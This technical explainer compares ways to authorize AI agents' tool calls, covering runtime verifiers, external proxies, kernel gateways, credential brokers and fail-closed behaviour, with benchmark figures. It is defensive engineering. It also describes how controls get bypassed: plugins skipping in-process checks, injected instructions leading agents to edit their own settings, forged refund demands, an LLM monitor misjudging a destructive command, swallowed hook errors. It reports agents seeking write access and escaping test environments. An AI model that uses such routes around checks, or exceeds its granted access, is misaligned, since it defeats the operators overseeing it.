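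With public-key signatures, a plugin that copied all of the runtime's memory still couldn't produce a refund token for order 9920. The public key needs protection from replacement, though it doesn't need to be secret. An attacker who substitutes a different public key can sign tokens with the matching private key, and the verifier will accept them as if they came from the order system. An attacker who can edit the verifier's rules can bypass the check without replacing the key.

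The runtime holds one private key, which it uses to sign call proofs. A plugin that copies this key along with the current tokens can use those tokens within their limits until they expire, and can derive narrower ones. If 40 customers each have an unspent 50-euro token, this theft exposes up to 2,000 euros, but only on those customers' orders.

All of this matters only where an uncompromised component still checks the token. If the payment provider accepts any request that carries the shop's payment key, a plugin that finds the key in the runtime's memory doesn't need a token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against giving agents long-lived credentials such as API keys. A trusted service called a credential broker can instead issue short-lived credentials for a specific task. The broker can stop issuing credentials as soon as the shop discovers an attack, but OpenAI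 warns that those already issued remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

### Separating the tools, the verifier and the policy

The shop can put barriers between the verifier and the code around it. Each barrier has a price and leaves something open.

| Measure | Adversary it helps against | Main cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in separate processes with their own user accounts | Malicious tools and code that an agent runs through a tool | Developers must pass data between processes and manage more accounts | Plugins and libraries that stay in the runtime |
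| Tools in WebAssembly | Malicious tools | Developers must recompile tools and provide every outside function they need | Flaws in the WebAssembly compiler, and functions that permit too much |
| Verifier in its own process and account | Malicious plugins and code running as the runtime's user | The shop has another service to run, and the payment key must move into it | Theft of valid tokens from the runtime |
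| Policy files that the agent can't write | Code running as the agent's user | A person must deploy every change | The copy of the policy in the runtime's memory |
| Gateway in the operating system's kernel | Malicious plugins and code running as the agent's user | The team must adopt or maintain special kernel code | Flaws in the kernel, and paths that the gateway doesn't cover |

The runtime isolates the label script by starting it as a separate process, under an account that can't read the runtime's files, and sending it the order details. The separate account is essential because a script under the runtime's own account could still change the policy. Open Security Architecture, a collection of security design patterns, goes further and recommends a separate process space for each agent session, so that one compromised session can't reach the memory, files or network connections of another.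 For high-risk agents, it suggests stronger isolation than an ordinary container provides, using tools such as gVisor, which handles system calls in place of the host's kernel, or Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines.

WebAssembly is a portable program format that confines code inside a process. A WebAssembly module can address only its own memory and call only the functions that the host program supplies. If the label tool receives only functions for reading the current order and saving a PDF, it cannot access the verifier's memory or the payment key. WebAssembly suits small, self-contained tools, but a tool that depends on native libraries or starts other programs may need a rewrite. A framework plugin that works directly on the runtime's objects is a poor fit for either kind of isolation.

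Moving the verifier to another process under another account is useful when the shop can't vouch for all the code left in the runtime, such as third-party libraries. A plugin in the runtime can't alter the verifier there, but it can ignore a denial as long as the refund function and the payment key are in the runtime. The verifier's process should therefore hold the payment key and start the refund itself. The runtime sends it the proposed call with the token, and receives either a denial or the refund's result. A malicious plugin can then obtain refunds only with valid tokens that it finds in the session records.

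Protecting the policy files is easier. The operator stores the rules, the trusted public key and the runtime's program files under a different account, and gives the agent's account read-only access. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system block all writes to an agent's configuration files and extensions, and that a user's approval shouldn't override the block on sensitive paths. Otherwise, an injected instruction could cause the agent to try to edit its own settings, and a tired user might approve the change. The restriction also stops the agent from installing useful extensions, so someone else has to install them.

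### Governed MCP, a gateway in the operating system's kernel

Son argues that checks on tool calls belong in the operating system's kernel, where ordinary programs can't alter them. Governed MCP is a gateway built into Anima OS, an operating system that Son wrote in about 286,000 lines of Rust. Agents run as WebAssembly modules and can reach files, the network and tools only through 18 functions that the kernel provides. Each tool call passes through six layers:

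1. A schema check rejects malformed calls and unknown tools.
2. A trust check compares the agent's trust level with the level that the tool requires.
3. A rate limit stops floods of calls.
4. A text filter looks for known injection phrases and suspicious encodings.
5. A language model judges whether the call is dangerous.
6. Twelve policy principles block particular actions, such as shell commands on the system's password file.

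The gateway logs its decisions, and each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes are detectable. After a restart, the log starts a new chain with no link to the old one.

In the fifth layer, the gateway prompts the model to judge whether the action is dangerous. It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Dangerous" and "Safe" as the next word, without generating an answer. Son calls this method ProbeLogits. The gateway denies the call if the model's confidence in "Dangerous" is above 0.90. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it allows the call but logs a warning. If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every call. A model with 7 billion parameters took 358 milliseconds per judgment, while the other layers and the log together took about 11 microseconds, so the model limits the gateway to about 2.8 calls per second.

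Son listed 59 paths from agents to the system to find out whether any could bypass the gateway. Forty-three went through a check, and 10 only read harmless information or used no protected resource. The other six, which include `fetch` and `send_msg`, reached protected resources without a check. All six are system calls for ordinary programs, not functions the kernel offers to WebAssembly agents. Son withdrew an earlier claim that the gateway covered all 123 paths, and now claims complete mediation only for the WebAssembly functions and the MCP tools.

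A check that an agent can't bypass can still give the wrong answer. Son wrote and labelled 101 tool calls, and the gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. It blocked only 10 of the dangerous calls with the language model switched off, and 31 with only the text filter switched off, one more than the full version. Son also describes a shell command that would hide every file in a website's folder by renaming it, which the model classified as routine maintenance. No formal study has yet tested the gateway against outside attackers.

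Those errors come from asking a model to guess whether a call is dangerous. A token verifier in the same position wouldn't need to guess about refunds. But if a shell command's danger depends on where it runs, the verifier couldn't judge it unless the token's limits described that command exactly.

The design also relies on Cranelift, the compiler that translates WebAssembly into machine code. A faulty translation could let an agent access memory outside its own, and Son cites flaws of this kind found between 2021 and 2023. To guard against attackers who can exploit them, Son recommends a hypervisor, which uses the processor's hardware to confine the agent to a virtual machine. The gateway's checks would run inside that machine. Anima OS doesn't verify that the language model it loads at startup is genuine, so a substituted model could approve anything. The gateway also can't yet connect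 to outside MCP servers over HTTP, which many agents would need.

Another difficulty is the size of Anima OS's kernel, which has about 194,000 lines of code. A line of Rust often compiles to several instructions, so the kernel is probably larger than the supervisor that Anderson considered too big for a reference monitor. Son argues that the gateway is verifiable because each kind of call has a single entry point. This design makes it easier to confirm that calls reach the check, but a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could still let an attacker alter the check.

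### NVIDIA's case for enforcement outside the agent's process

NVIDIA argues that an agent ends up policing itself if its guardrails run in the process they are supposed to guard. It has in mind agents that run for hours with a shell, live credentials and the ability to rewrite their own tools. It accepts that the protections built into coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor are valuable, but wants the final control to be out of the agent's reach. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), reports of agents escaping test environments and entering systems without permission helped drive the company's work.

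OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime, places each agent in a sandbox with a supervisor. *How OpenShell Works* explains that the supervisor runs inside the sandbox workload and launches the agent. Network requests pass through the supervisor, which checks them against the operator's policy. Landlock and seccomp, the Linux controls on files and system calls, restrict the agent further. NVIDIA notes that such kernel-level controls stay in place when the agent runs generated code or starts other programs. The operator fixes the file rules when creating the sandbox but can change the network rules while the agent works. OpenShell thus separates the supervisor from the agent by process and privilege, and both can be on the same machine.

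Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an NVIDIA test in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. The test had ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. NVIDIA's OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This result supports having a deterministic check behind an AI reviewer. But NVIDIA tested its own product against a single goal, and one caught mistake is too little evidence to estimate how often OpenShell would catch others.

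A compromised host could also defeat the supervisor, because the attacker would control the kernel that separates it from the agent. For this case NVIDIA offers Sentry, an optional monitor that runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor for network traffic. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, BlueField-4 sits between the agent and its model, so Sentry can watch that traffic independently of the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* repeats the company's claim that Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds. Sentry requires supported hardware, which a small shop is unlikely to own.

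### What a standard asks for, and the case for a check in the runtime

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* comes from OWASP, an organization that publishes widely used guidance on software security. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, reports that the standard forbids leaving access decisions to the model and requires the decision point to be isolated from the agent's execution environment. Baran writes for Cerbos, which sells a separate policy engine and so benefits from a strict reading. The AISVS assigns each requirement one of three levels, from a baseline for every AI system to measures for critical infrastructure, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least the second. A team that wants to comply should therefore check both the wording of the isolation requirement and its level.

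By Baran's account, a verifier in the same process as the agent's tools would fail the requirement, but one in its own process could meet it. If the tools run elsewhere and the verifier shares the runtime's process with only reviewed code, the result is less clear, because it depends on whether "the agent's execution environment" includes the runtime. Isolating the decision point doesn't protect the enforcement point in the dispatcher.

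Defenders of a check inside the runtime reply that the model never holds the runtime's privileges. tianpan.co (2026) explains that the runtime requests a decision from the policy engine, never from the model. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* follows this pattern with a decision engine that developers can call from Python, Node.js, .NET or Rust, and the host program enforces the engine's decision. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance that calls denying tool calls by default, at the point of invocation, the most critical design pattern for agent security. Both sides accept that guidance's further claim that the model is never the control.

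The two sides disagree mainly about which code an attacker can run. NVIDIA's argument holds only if attacker-chosen code can run with the agent process's privileges, through a shell, a generated tool or an installed skill. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, similarly treats the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates an agent's work, as potentially compromised. Son's threat model is less consistent with attacks that skip or replace a check in the runtime. It covers injected instructions, jailbreaks and malicious tool results, which all reach the runtime as text, and an attacker would also need a way to turn that text into code there.

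The reply assumes instead that every tool able to run code does so without the runtime's privileges, and that the runtime's plugins and libraries are trustworthy. A team can't assume either, because an agent runtime doesn't inherently provide isolation or sandboxing, as OpenAI points out.

The shop can make the reply's premise reasonable for the support agent by running the label script under a separate account and loading only reviewed plugins. A coding agent with a shell under the runtime's account meets NVIDIA's premise as soon as it runs a command. Its verifier needs at least a separate process and account, and the credentials for any irreversible action have to move there too.

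## The delay a check adds and what happens when it fails

Moving the verifier into its own process protects it from the runtime's plugins, but each tool call must then wait for a response from outside the runtime. If no response comes, the dispatcher can refuse the call (fail closed) or let it run unchecked (fail open). A slow or unreliable check may tempt operators to set the dispatcher to fail open.

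### Where the time goes

Verifying a signature usually takes well under a millisecond. Prakash measured averages of 0.049 ms in Rust and 0.189 ms in Python for the Agent Identity Protocol's single-hop token. With five delegations, the Rust figure rose to 0.745 ms.

Policy evaluation can be even faster. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), the Agent Governance Toolkit took a median of 0.0054 ms to evaluate one rule and 0.0193 ms to evaluate 100.

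The delay from running a check in a separate process depends on whether that process is already running. A check by fak took 6.9 ms when it had to start a new process and about 0.0024 ms inside the existing one. In AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC* benchmark, a policy service that was already running took about 0.08 ms to make and return a decision over an open connection.

A network adds its own round-trip time, often under a millisecond within a data centre and 100 ms or more between continents.

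Reading and writing records can take longer than the check itself. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, timed a proxy that shows each agent only the tools its role permits. The proxy took a median of 1.523 ms, of which a database query took 1.385 ms and the token check 0.047 ms. In Microsoft's benchmark, writing a tamper-evident log took 68% of the time for the full set of checks. If the shop's verifier keeps its budgets and its record of used call proofs in a database on another machine, it waits for the network even when it runs inside the runtime.

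All of these checks are deterministic. Using a language model to judge each call is much slower. Son's gateway, which does this, took 358 ms.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

| Source | Machine | Operation timed | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash | Apple M3 Max | Verifying a single-hop token | None | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python (means) |
| Prakash | Apple M3 Max | An HTTP tool call on one machine, with token creation and verification | 0.301 ms without a token | 0.222 ms added (mean) |
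| Liu, HCP | One shared host | Copying a file through a real MCP server, with one read and one write | 2.28 ms without HCP | 0.26 and 0.31 ms added in two passes (medians) |
| Microsoft, policy only | Intel Core i7, Windows 11 | A policy decision in process, in Python | 0.0005 ms for an action without checks | 0.0086 ms (median) |
| Microsoft, all checks | Intel Core i7, Windows 11 | Policy, trust and privilege checks, plus the log | 0.0005 ms for an action without checks | 0.069 ms (median) |
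| Uppala | One local server | A request for the list of tools | None | 1.523 ms in the proxy, 2.781 ms for the client (medians) |
| fak | Apple M3 Pro | A permission check in process | 6.9 ms with a new process | 0.0024 ms |

The table doesn't show which design is fastest, because the measured operations differ. fak's figure is about a twentieth of Prakash's Rust figure, but Prakash timed a signature check, while fak's policy relies mainly on tool names and text patterns. Uppala timed requests to list tools, so that figure doesn't measure the delay of a tool call. Liu's figure covers two tool calls and the records that HCP keeps about them. In the same test, Liu's separately written gateway added only 0.10 and 0.03 ms.

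Percentages are even less comparable. Prakash's 0.222 ms is 74% of a local HTTP call that does almost nothing. In a live run with two agents and a language model, the protocol added 2.351 ms, only 0.086% of the 2,749 ms total. Verification alone averaged 1.455 ms in that run, about twice the slowest result from Prakash's isolated benchmarks. A benchmark that repeats one operation thousands of times can therefore underestimate how long that operation takes in a working agent.

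Medians also don't show how slow the slowest calls are. When Microsoft announced its toolkit, it claimed a delay below 0.1 ms for 99% of calls. Its benchmark supports this for the policy check alone, which took 0.0321 ms at the 99th percentile, but the full set of checks took 0.416 ms at that percentile.

fak's two figures differ by a factor of about 2,800, but its developers warn that a new process for every check is "a baseline nobody actually runs". A running service like AI Agent Assembly's is a fairer comparison, and its 0.08 ms is only about 33 times fak's in-process time, even before allowing for different machines and software. According to fak's README, fak itself starts a private gateway when it supervises another program's agent, so the 2.4 microseconds are not the whole delay in that arrangement.

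### A session of 1,000 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, one after another, with one model request before each. If *c* is the time for the token check, *h* the time for a local HTTP exchange and *r* the network round trip, the total delay is

1,000 × (*c* + *h* + *r*).

Prakash's Python figure gives *c* ≈ 0.2 ms, and the local HTTP call without a token gives *h* ≈ 0.3 ms. Liu measured a median of 4.6 seconds per request for one recent GPT model, so 1,000 requests would take the model roughly 4,600 seconds, or 77 minutes.

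| Place of the check | Delay per call | Delay for 1,000 calls | Compared with the model's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the runtime | 0.2 ms | 0.2 seconds | 0.004% |
| Proxy on the same machine | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 ms | 0.5 seconds | 0.01% |
| Proxy with a 2 ms network round trip | 0.2 + 0.3 + 2 = 2.5 ms | 2.5 seconds | 0.05% |

A database query as long as Uppala's would add 1.4 seconds to each total. Prakash's runs used a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took about one second for the first agent's request. At that speed, the distant proxy's 2.5 seconds would still be only 0.25% of the model's time.

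The proxy also has to keep its network connection open. If the runtime opened a new encrypted connection for every call, each call would typically need two more round trips. That would add 4 ms per call, or 4 seconds over 1,000 calls.

The difference matters more when no model is involved. If the shop's nightly job resent 50,000 emails one at a time, the distant proxy would add about two minutes and the in-process check would add ten seconds.

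The shop can't use the average delay to decide how long to wait before giving up on a check. At 1,000 requests per second, AI Agent Assembly's service answered half of them within 0.144 ms and 99% within 0.803 ms, but the slowest took 10.89 ms. With a timeout of 1 ms, a client would have abandoned between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 checks, even though the service was working normally. Whether the tool calls awaiting those checks run depends on how the client handles failure.

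### Do slow checks lead operators to fail open?

fak's developers argue that they do. Hooks, policy services and judging models outside the runtime sometimes crash or time out. If every such failure blocked a tool call, the agent would keep getting stuck, so most designs let the call proceed. Attackers and heavy traffic can both cause timeouts, so the check may disappear when the operator needs it most. A check inside the runtime is cheap and has no connection to lose, which makes refusing on any error affordable.

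They imagine four checks on each of 1,000 calls. Starting a process for each check would take 28 seconds in total, while running the checks inside the existing process would take 10 ms. They consider 28 seconds unacceptable, but it adds only 0.6% to 4,600 seconds of model time. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to fail open, even with the slowest arrangement in the comparison.

The point about reliability is stronger, since a proxy that often fails to answer stops useful work. But fak's developers cite no survey for the claim that most designs fail open, and some external checks fail closed. Baran describes a hook in the LiteLLM proxy that refuses the call when it can't reach the policy engine. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* sets the same rule for actions that are risky or change data, and applies it even when the audit system is full. Only low-risk reads may continue, and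 only in some cases. These examples don't show how often operators choose to fail closed.

Claude Code's hooks provide evidence for fak's position. The `PreToolUse` hook runs a command before a tool call and reads its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, code 2 blocks the call, while any other nonzero code counts as a non-blocking error and execution continues. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* stresses that this includes code 1, which many programs return for an ordinary failure. So if the verifier crashes with code 1, the hook doesn't stop the call.

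A short script can change this behaviour:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
/opt/shop/verify-call || exit 2
```

If the verifier crashes, is missing or returns any error code, the script returns 2 and Claude Code blocks the call. The script can't block the call if the script itself fails to start. It also doesn't catch a faulty verifier that returns 0 without printing a decision. Anthropic explains that the call then goes through Claude Code's normal permission process.

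An in-process check can fail open just as easily, for example if a developer catches every exception and then runs the tool. Running the check in-process removes some causes of failure, but the error-handling code still determines whether the tool call runs when the check fails.

### CoSAI's guidance on failure

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from companies such as Google, Amazon and IBM. It requires gateways for high-capability agents to fail closed and to have a clearly defined safe fallback, such as handing decisions to a person or halting the agent. This requirement doesn't extend to simpler agents.

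CoSAI's high-capability category starts with agents that plan several steps within one field of work, such as an invoice-processing agent. The shop's support agent probably qualifies, since it looks up orders, decides on refunds and writes to customers. In its earlier, more flexible principles, CoSAI (2025) tells developers to choose between halting, offering limited but predictable functions, and stopping quickly, depending on the risk of the work.

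Baran notes that refusing the call meets only half of the 2026 requirement, because the team still has to decide what happens next. While the verifier is down, the shop could let the agent keep answering general questions and send refund requests to a colleague. The colleague should issue the refund through the staff system, because a click in the chat still can't replace a token.

CoSAI also requires enforcement at both the gateway and the final tool or data system, so the payment provider's own limits would still apply if the shop's gateway failed open by mistake.

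### Four failures and how to test for them

If the shop's runtime crashes, the verifier and the dispatcher both stop, so no new tool call can start there. Other runtimes continue. If the verifier kept used call proofs and budgets only in memory, it loses them in the crash, and after the restart it could accept an old proof again while its token is still valid. Liu's HCP has a related limitation, as it guarantees single use of an approval only within one running process.

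HCP's memory use could cause a crash. HCP keeps every task and log entry, so its memory use grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 file copies, compared with 0.7 MB for the separate gateway. At HCP's rate, 100,000 copies would add 770 MB, so a long-running system would have to move old records elsewhere.

When a proxy that fails closed goes down, every agent behind it loses access to its tools. Even 99.9% availability means almost nine hours of downtime a year. A second proxy reduces the risk, provided both share budgets and a record of used proofs. A runtime could avoid the outage by connecting directly to the tool server when the proxy doesn't answer, but those calls would go unchecked.

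Changing a tool can have much the same effect as an outage. Baran warns that a rule stops matching when someone renames the argument it refers to. If a developer changed `amount_eur` to `amount`, the shop's verifier would deny every refund even though all its components were running.

**A stale revocation list** causes no error or delay. The verifier doesn't find the revoked token on its old list, so it allows the call. If updates that normally arrive every 30 seconds stop, a revoked token remains usable until it expires, which in the shop can take up to ten minutes. CoSAI recommends that runtime components subscribe to revocation events and reject revoked tokens immediately, but a subscription can also fail silently. The order system should therefore send a signed, dated list at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed. The verifier can then refuse all refunds once its list is more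 than, say, two minutes old.

A hook failure can go unnoticed if the framework treats it as a warning. Claude Code shows a notice in the session's transcript, which nobody may read while the agent works unattended.

| Failure | Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of the runtime | Kill the runtime just after a test refund, restart it and send the same call proof again | The verifier denies the repeat, and the budget still includes the first refund |
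| Proxy outage | Stop the proxy while several agents are working; then repeat the test with a proxy that accepts connections but never answers | The provider's test account receives no new refunds, and the agents pass requests to staff within a set time |
| Stale revocation list | Block updates, revoke a token and keep presenting it | The verifier denies the token as soon as the list exceeds its age limit |
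| Swallowed hook error | Make the hook return code 1, crash, hang and go missing, one at a time, while proposing a call that creates a harmless file | The file never appears |

Apart from the deliberate fault, each test call needs a valid token and enough budget, so that an unrelated denial can't make the test pass. For the same reason, each call needs a fresh call proof, except in the crash test.

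## Choosing the runtime, an external proxy or both

The runtime's plugins can tamper with a verifier inside the runtime but not with an external proxy. However, the proxy checks only the calls that pass through it. The choice depends mainly on where the tools run, who can change the agent's code and which component holds the credentials.

### How a proxy verifies a call

Suppose the shop's refund tool runs on a remote MCP server, and the shop places a proxy in front of it. The runtime's settings now contain the proxy's address instead of the server's. When the model proposes a refund of 30 euros on order 4471, the call goes through five steps:

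1. The runtime connects to the proxy and sends the tool name, the arguments, the refund token and the call proof.
2. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because the runtime's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which answers in place of the tool server.
3. The proxy checks the token and the arguments by the same procedure as a verifier in the runtime.
4. If the call passes, the proxy opens a second connection, to the real server, adds the payment credential and sends the refund.
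5. The proxy logs the outcome and returns the result to the runtime.

If a call fails the check, the external proxy returns an error to the runtime and doesn't forward the call to the tool server. The payment credential never enters the runtime, so a malicious plugin there can't copy it.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a proxy of this kind for MCP. Its tokens, called mandates, are named after an Italian civil law contract under which one person acts on another's behalf. The person or organization the agent acts for signs the mandate, which lists the tools the agent may use, with limits on arguments and running totals. Each permission specifies whether a matching call runs immediately, waits for a person's confirmation or never runs.

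The shop could let refunds of up to 50 euros run immediately and hold those between 50 and 100 euros for a colleague to review. The colleague would see the exact call beside the clause that covers it. The decision doesn't involve a language model. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi offers a plan for measuring it but no results.

### Three claims and their conditions

Racioppi claims completeness, non-bypassability and neutrality for a proxy in this position. Each claim depends on something outside the proxy.

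The proxy's log is complete only if every tool listing, call and result passes through the proxy. This holds for tools the agent reaches through the proxy, but not for the script that makes return labels on the shop's own machine. To include the script, the shop would have to turn it into a tool server behind the proxy and stop the runtime from starting it directly. The shop would have to do the same for any built-in shell or file tool, or switch it off.

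Non-bypassability means that an agent can't call a tool without going through the proxy. In Mandato's design, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a certificate. The protection therefore depends on the tool servers refusing every other caller. If the payment server also accepted the shop's old API key from any address, code that found the key could bypass the proxy and make refunds.

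Many tool servers accept calls from anyone. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, in which more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw. When a server accepts calls from anyone, the organization running the agent has to block the runtime's direct network route to that server.

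Neutrality means that the team only changes an address and doesn't have to modify agents or tool servers. This holds for most program code, but meeting the other two claims requires changing the tool servers' settings and local tools. The runtime must also attach the right customer's token to each call. If one runtime serves 40 customers over a single connection, the proxy can't tell from a refund request which customer is writing.

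### Why custody of credentials makes a proxy hard to avoid

A team that relies only on network rules has to find and block every route around the proxy. If only the proxy holds the credentials, a route the team missed is much less useful, because the service at the other end rejects requests that lack them.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) builds on this for agents that change cloud systems. The agents hold no credentials for making production changes. A separate service reviews each proposed change and signs a certificate for it. A broker then checks the certificate, carries out the change and records the result.

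In one example, an agent receives a certificate to open port 443 to an internal range of addresses. Before execution, the broker checks that the request matches the certificate and that the certificate hasn't been revoked or used. It also compares the current state of the network with its state at the time of approval. If someone has shut down that part of the network since then, the broker refuses the request.

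If every check passes, the broker obtains a temporary credential limited to the approved operation. The credential lasts 60 seconds in Kubernetes and at least 15 minutes on AWS.

The cloud services have to stop agents from bypassing the broker. On AWS, organization-wide rules block every identity except the broker's from making high-risk changes. In Kubernetes, the agents' accounts can't create, change or delete protected resources. Some limits, such as a particular port number, are too detailed for these permission systems, so the broker's proxy compares the request's contents with the certificate. If no component can enforce a limit, the broker doesn't issue the credential.

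He and Yu ran 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, including replayed certificates, altered requests and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker rejected every request it should have. But none of the nine scenarios bypassed the broker by using a forgotten credential directly with the cloud service, so the tests don't cover the assumption on which the whole design depends. He and Yu state this assumption, and a team that adopts the design has to test the assumption on its own accounts.

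Having the broker hold the credentials also concentrates risk, because anyone who takes over the broker can use everything it is allowed to use. He and Yu keep separate emergency credentials for human operators to use during outages, and agents must not have access to these credentials.

### What tests of a proxy and a broker found

Uppala's proxy controls which tools an agent can find as well as which it can call. Each of the 507 tools has a label such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent's token specifies a role. The proxy lists only the tools whose labels suit the role. It checks the role again when a call arrives, because a model might call a tool that wasn't on its list.

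Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool from another department. In one, a message to an analytics agent claims to come from the chief financial officer and demands an urgent refund of $5,000. Three models attempted the tasks under three conditions, and Uppala counted how often they chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | All tools visible, with a written list of permitted ones | Proxy shows permitted tools only |
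|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model that must choose from a list can't choose a tool that isn't on it. The other figures probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test, the models could choose not to call a tool, and 100 requests needed one that the agent wasn't allowed to use. With written instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of these cases, compared with only 13% for Llama.

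On 140 permitted requests, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with written instructions to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy denied none of the permitted calls, so the differences came from how the models chose among the tools they were shown.

Baran warns that hiding a tool does not block it. An agent that assembles its own tool list, or already has a tool's name, can still send the call, and only a check on that call stops it. Uppala's second check covers which tool is called but not the arguments, so a payments agent could still refund any order.

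Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is for agents that delegate to each other. It turns a person's permission into a token, then issues a narrower token at each delegation, tied to the receiving agent's identity. Every tool call passes through the broker. The tokens use an HMAC, which suits this arrangement because the broker both issues and verifies them, so no other component needs the secret key.

For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a runtime that gives every agent the same broad credential and lets the model decide what is permissible. All four of their attacks succeeded against it: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that sought more permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. The broker blocked all four, along with 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but this is weak evidence for the design because guessing a valid HMAC is practically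 impossible even when the rest of a system is badly designed.

The measurement of possible damage is more informative. In an invented company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent with the broad credential could perform all of them. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios. The ratio depends on the size of the invented company, but the number of actions the narrow token allows doesn't grow when the company adds tools.

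One attack succeeded, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. An attacker who could impersonate the victim agent to the broker could use that agent's stolen token, so the binding is only as strong as the system that identifies agents. The tests didn't use a live model, and the broker isn't yet connected to any of the frameworks Dantuluri and Sundi examined. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a gateway for agents, and they haven't released the broker's code.

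### Runtime and proxy compared

| Question | Verifier in the runtime | External proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover local tools? | Yes, if they start through the dispatcher | Only if the team moves them behind the proxy |
| What information does it have about the task? | The session, the user and the whole conversation | The request and whatever the runtime attaches to it |
| What if an attacker controls the runtime? | The attacker can skip or change the check | The attacker can't change the check but can use any tokens in the runtime |
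| What changes in the agent's code? | Each agent needs a dispatcher, hook or middleware | Often only an address, though tool servers need new rules |
| Can one policy cover many frameworks? | Yes, but each framework needs its own integration | Yes, for all the calls that pass through the proxy |
| How does revocation reach it? | Every runtime needs the current list | The team updates the proxy once, and this affects every agent behind it |
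| What does its log show? | Which message and token led to a call, though an attacker in the runtime could falsify new entries | Forwarded calls only, in a record that the agent can't alter |

The runtime has more information than an external proxy, which helps when a decision depends on the conversation, for example on whether an order number came from the customer or from an attached document. A proxy would have to get that history from the runtime, and a compromised runtime could falsify it. The extra information matters less when the token already states the order and the amount.

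A proxy misses calls to local tools and to tools that the model provider runs on its own servers. It can also miss part of a large request because, as Baran notes, a gateway reads only a limited portion of the body before asking for a decision. The proxy should refuse any call whose body exceeds that limit, since the unread part might contain the amount.

The runtime's verifier can't prove to a remote tool's operator that it checked the token. When a shop's agent calls a payment provider, for example, the provider receives only a request made with the shop's key. The runtime could attach a note that the check had succeeded, but a compromised runtime could attach the same note without checking anything.

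If the provider verified the refund token and the call proof itself, it would have better evidence. But the signatures still wouldn't prove that the runtime's own verifier had run, or that the customer, rather than an injected instruction, had prompted the refund.

A proxy's log is similarly weak evidence for an outsider, because the shop controls the proxy. Mandato chains its log entries by hash, as Son's gateway does, and regularly obtains an independent timestamp for the record, so even the operator can't rewrite it later without detection. Racioppi concedes that an operator could still suppress entries before the next timestamp.

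### Deciding on another host, executing in the runtime

Kodathala's aiAuthZ decides on a separate host whether to allow a tool call, and leaves execution to the runtime. It also checks which user is making the request. Each user signs every message with a personal key, and the signature covers the message, the session, the time and a single-use number. The gateway verifies the signature and records which user is active in the session.

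When the runtime checks a tool call with the gateway, it has to identify the latest verified message, which gives the gateway some information that would otherwise stay in the runtime. The gateway then applies that sender's role and limits on arguments and frequency. Someone who falsely claims to be the owner in a message doesn't gain the owner's permissions. The shop's customers have no signing keys, though, so its website would have to sign for them after they log in.

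Kodathala offers three remedies for a runtime that bypasses the gateway:

- A program checks the runtime's settings and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
- A restricted network gives the agent no exit except the gateway.
- The gateway keeps the credentials and forwards approved calls itself, which makes it a full proxy. Kodathala considers this the strongest remedy.

Kodathala tested aiAuthZ on nine incidents reconstructed from a study of live agents. The full version blocked all nine. A version without signed messages blocked only four because it couldn't distinguish the owner from an impostor. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison shows what the signatures add but doesn't show how aiAuthZ performs against a finished competing system.

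In simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, the gateway blocked all seven calls that two models made toward an attacker's goal. It also refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. Kodathala acknowledges that any policy with the same list of known recipients would have blocked the same seven calls. The tests did not compare the gateway with a check inside a runtime, so the case for making authorization decisions on another host rests on the threat of a compromised runtime, not on a measured difference in attacks blocked.

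### A second check at the tool server

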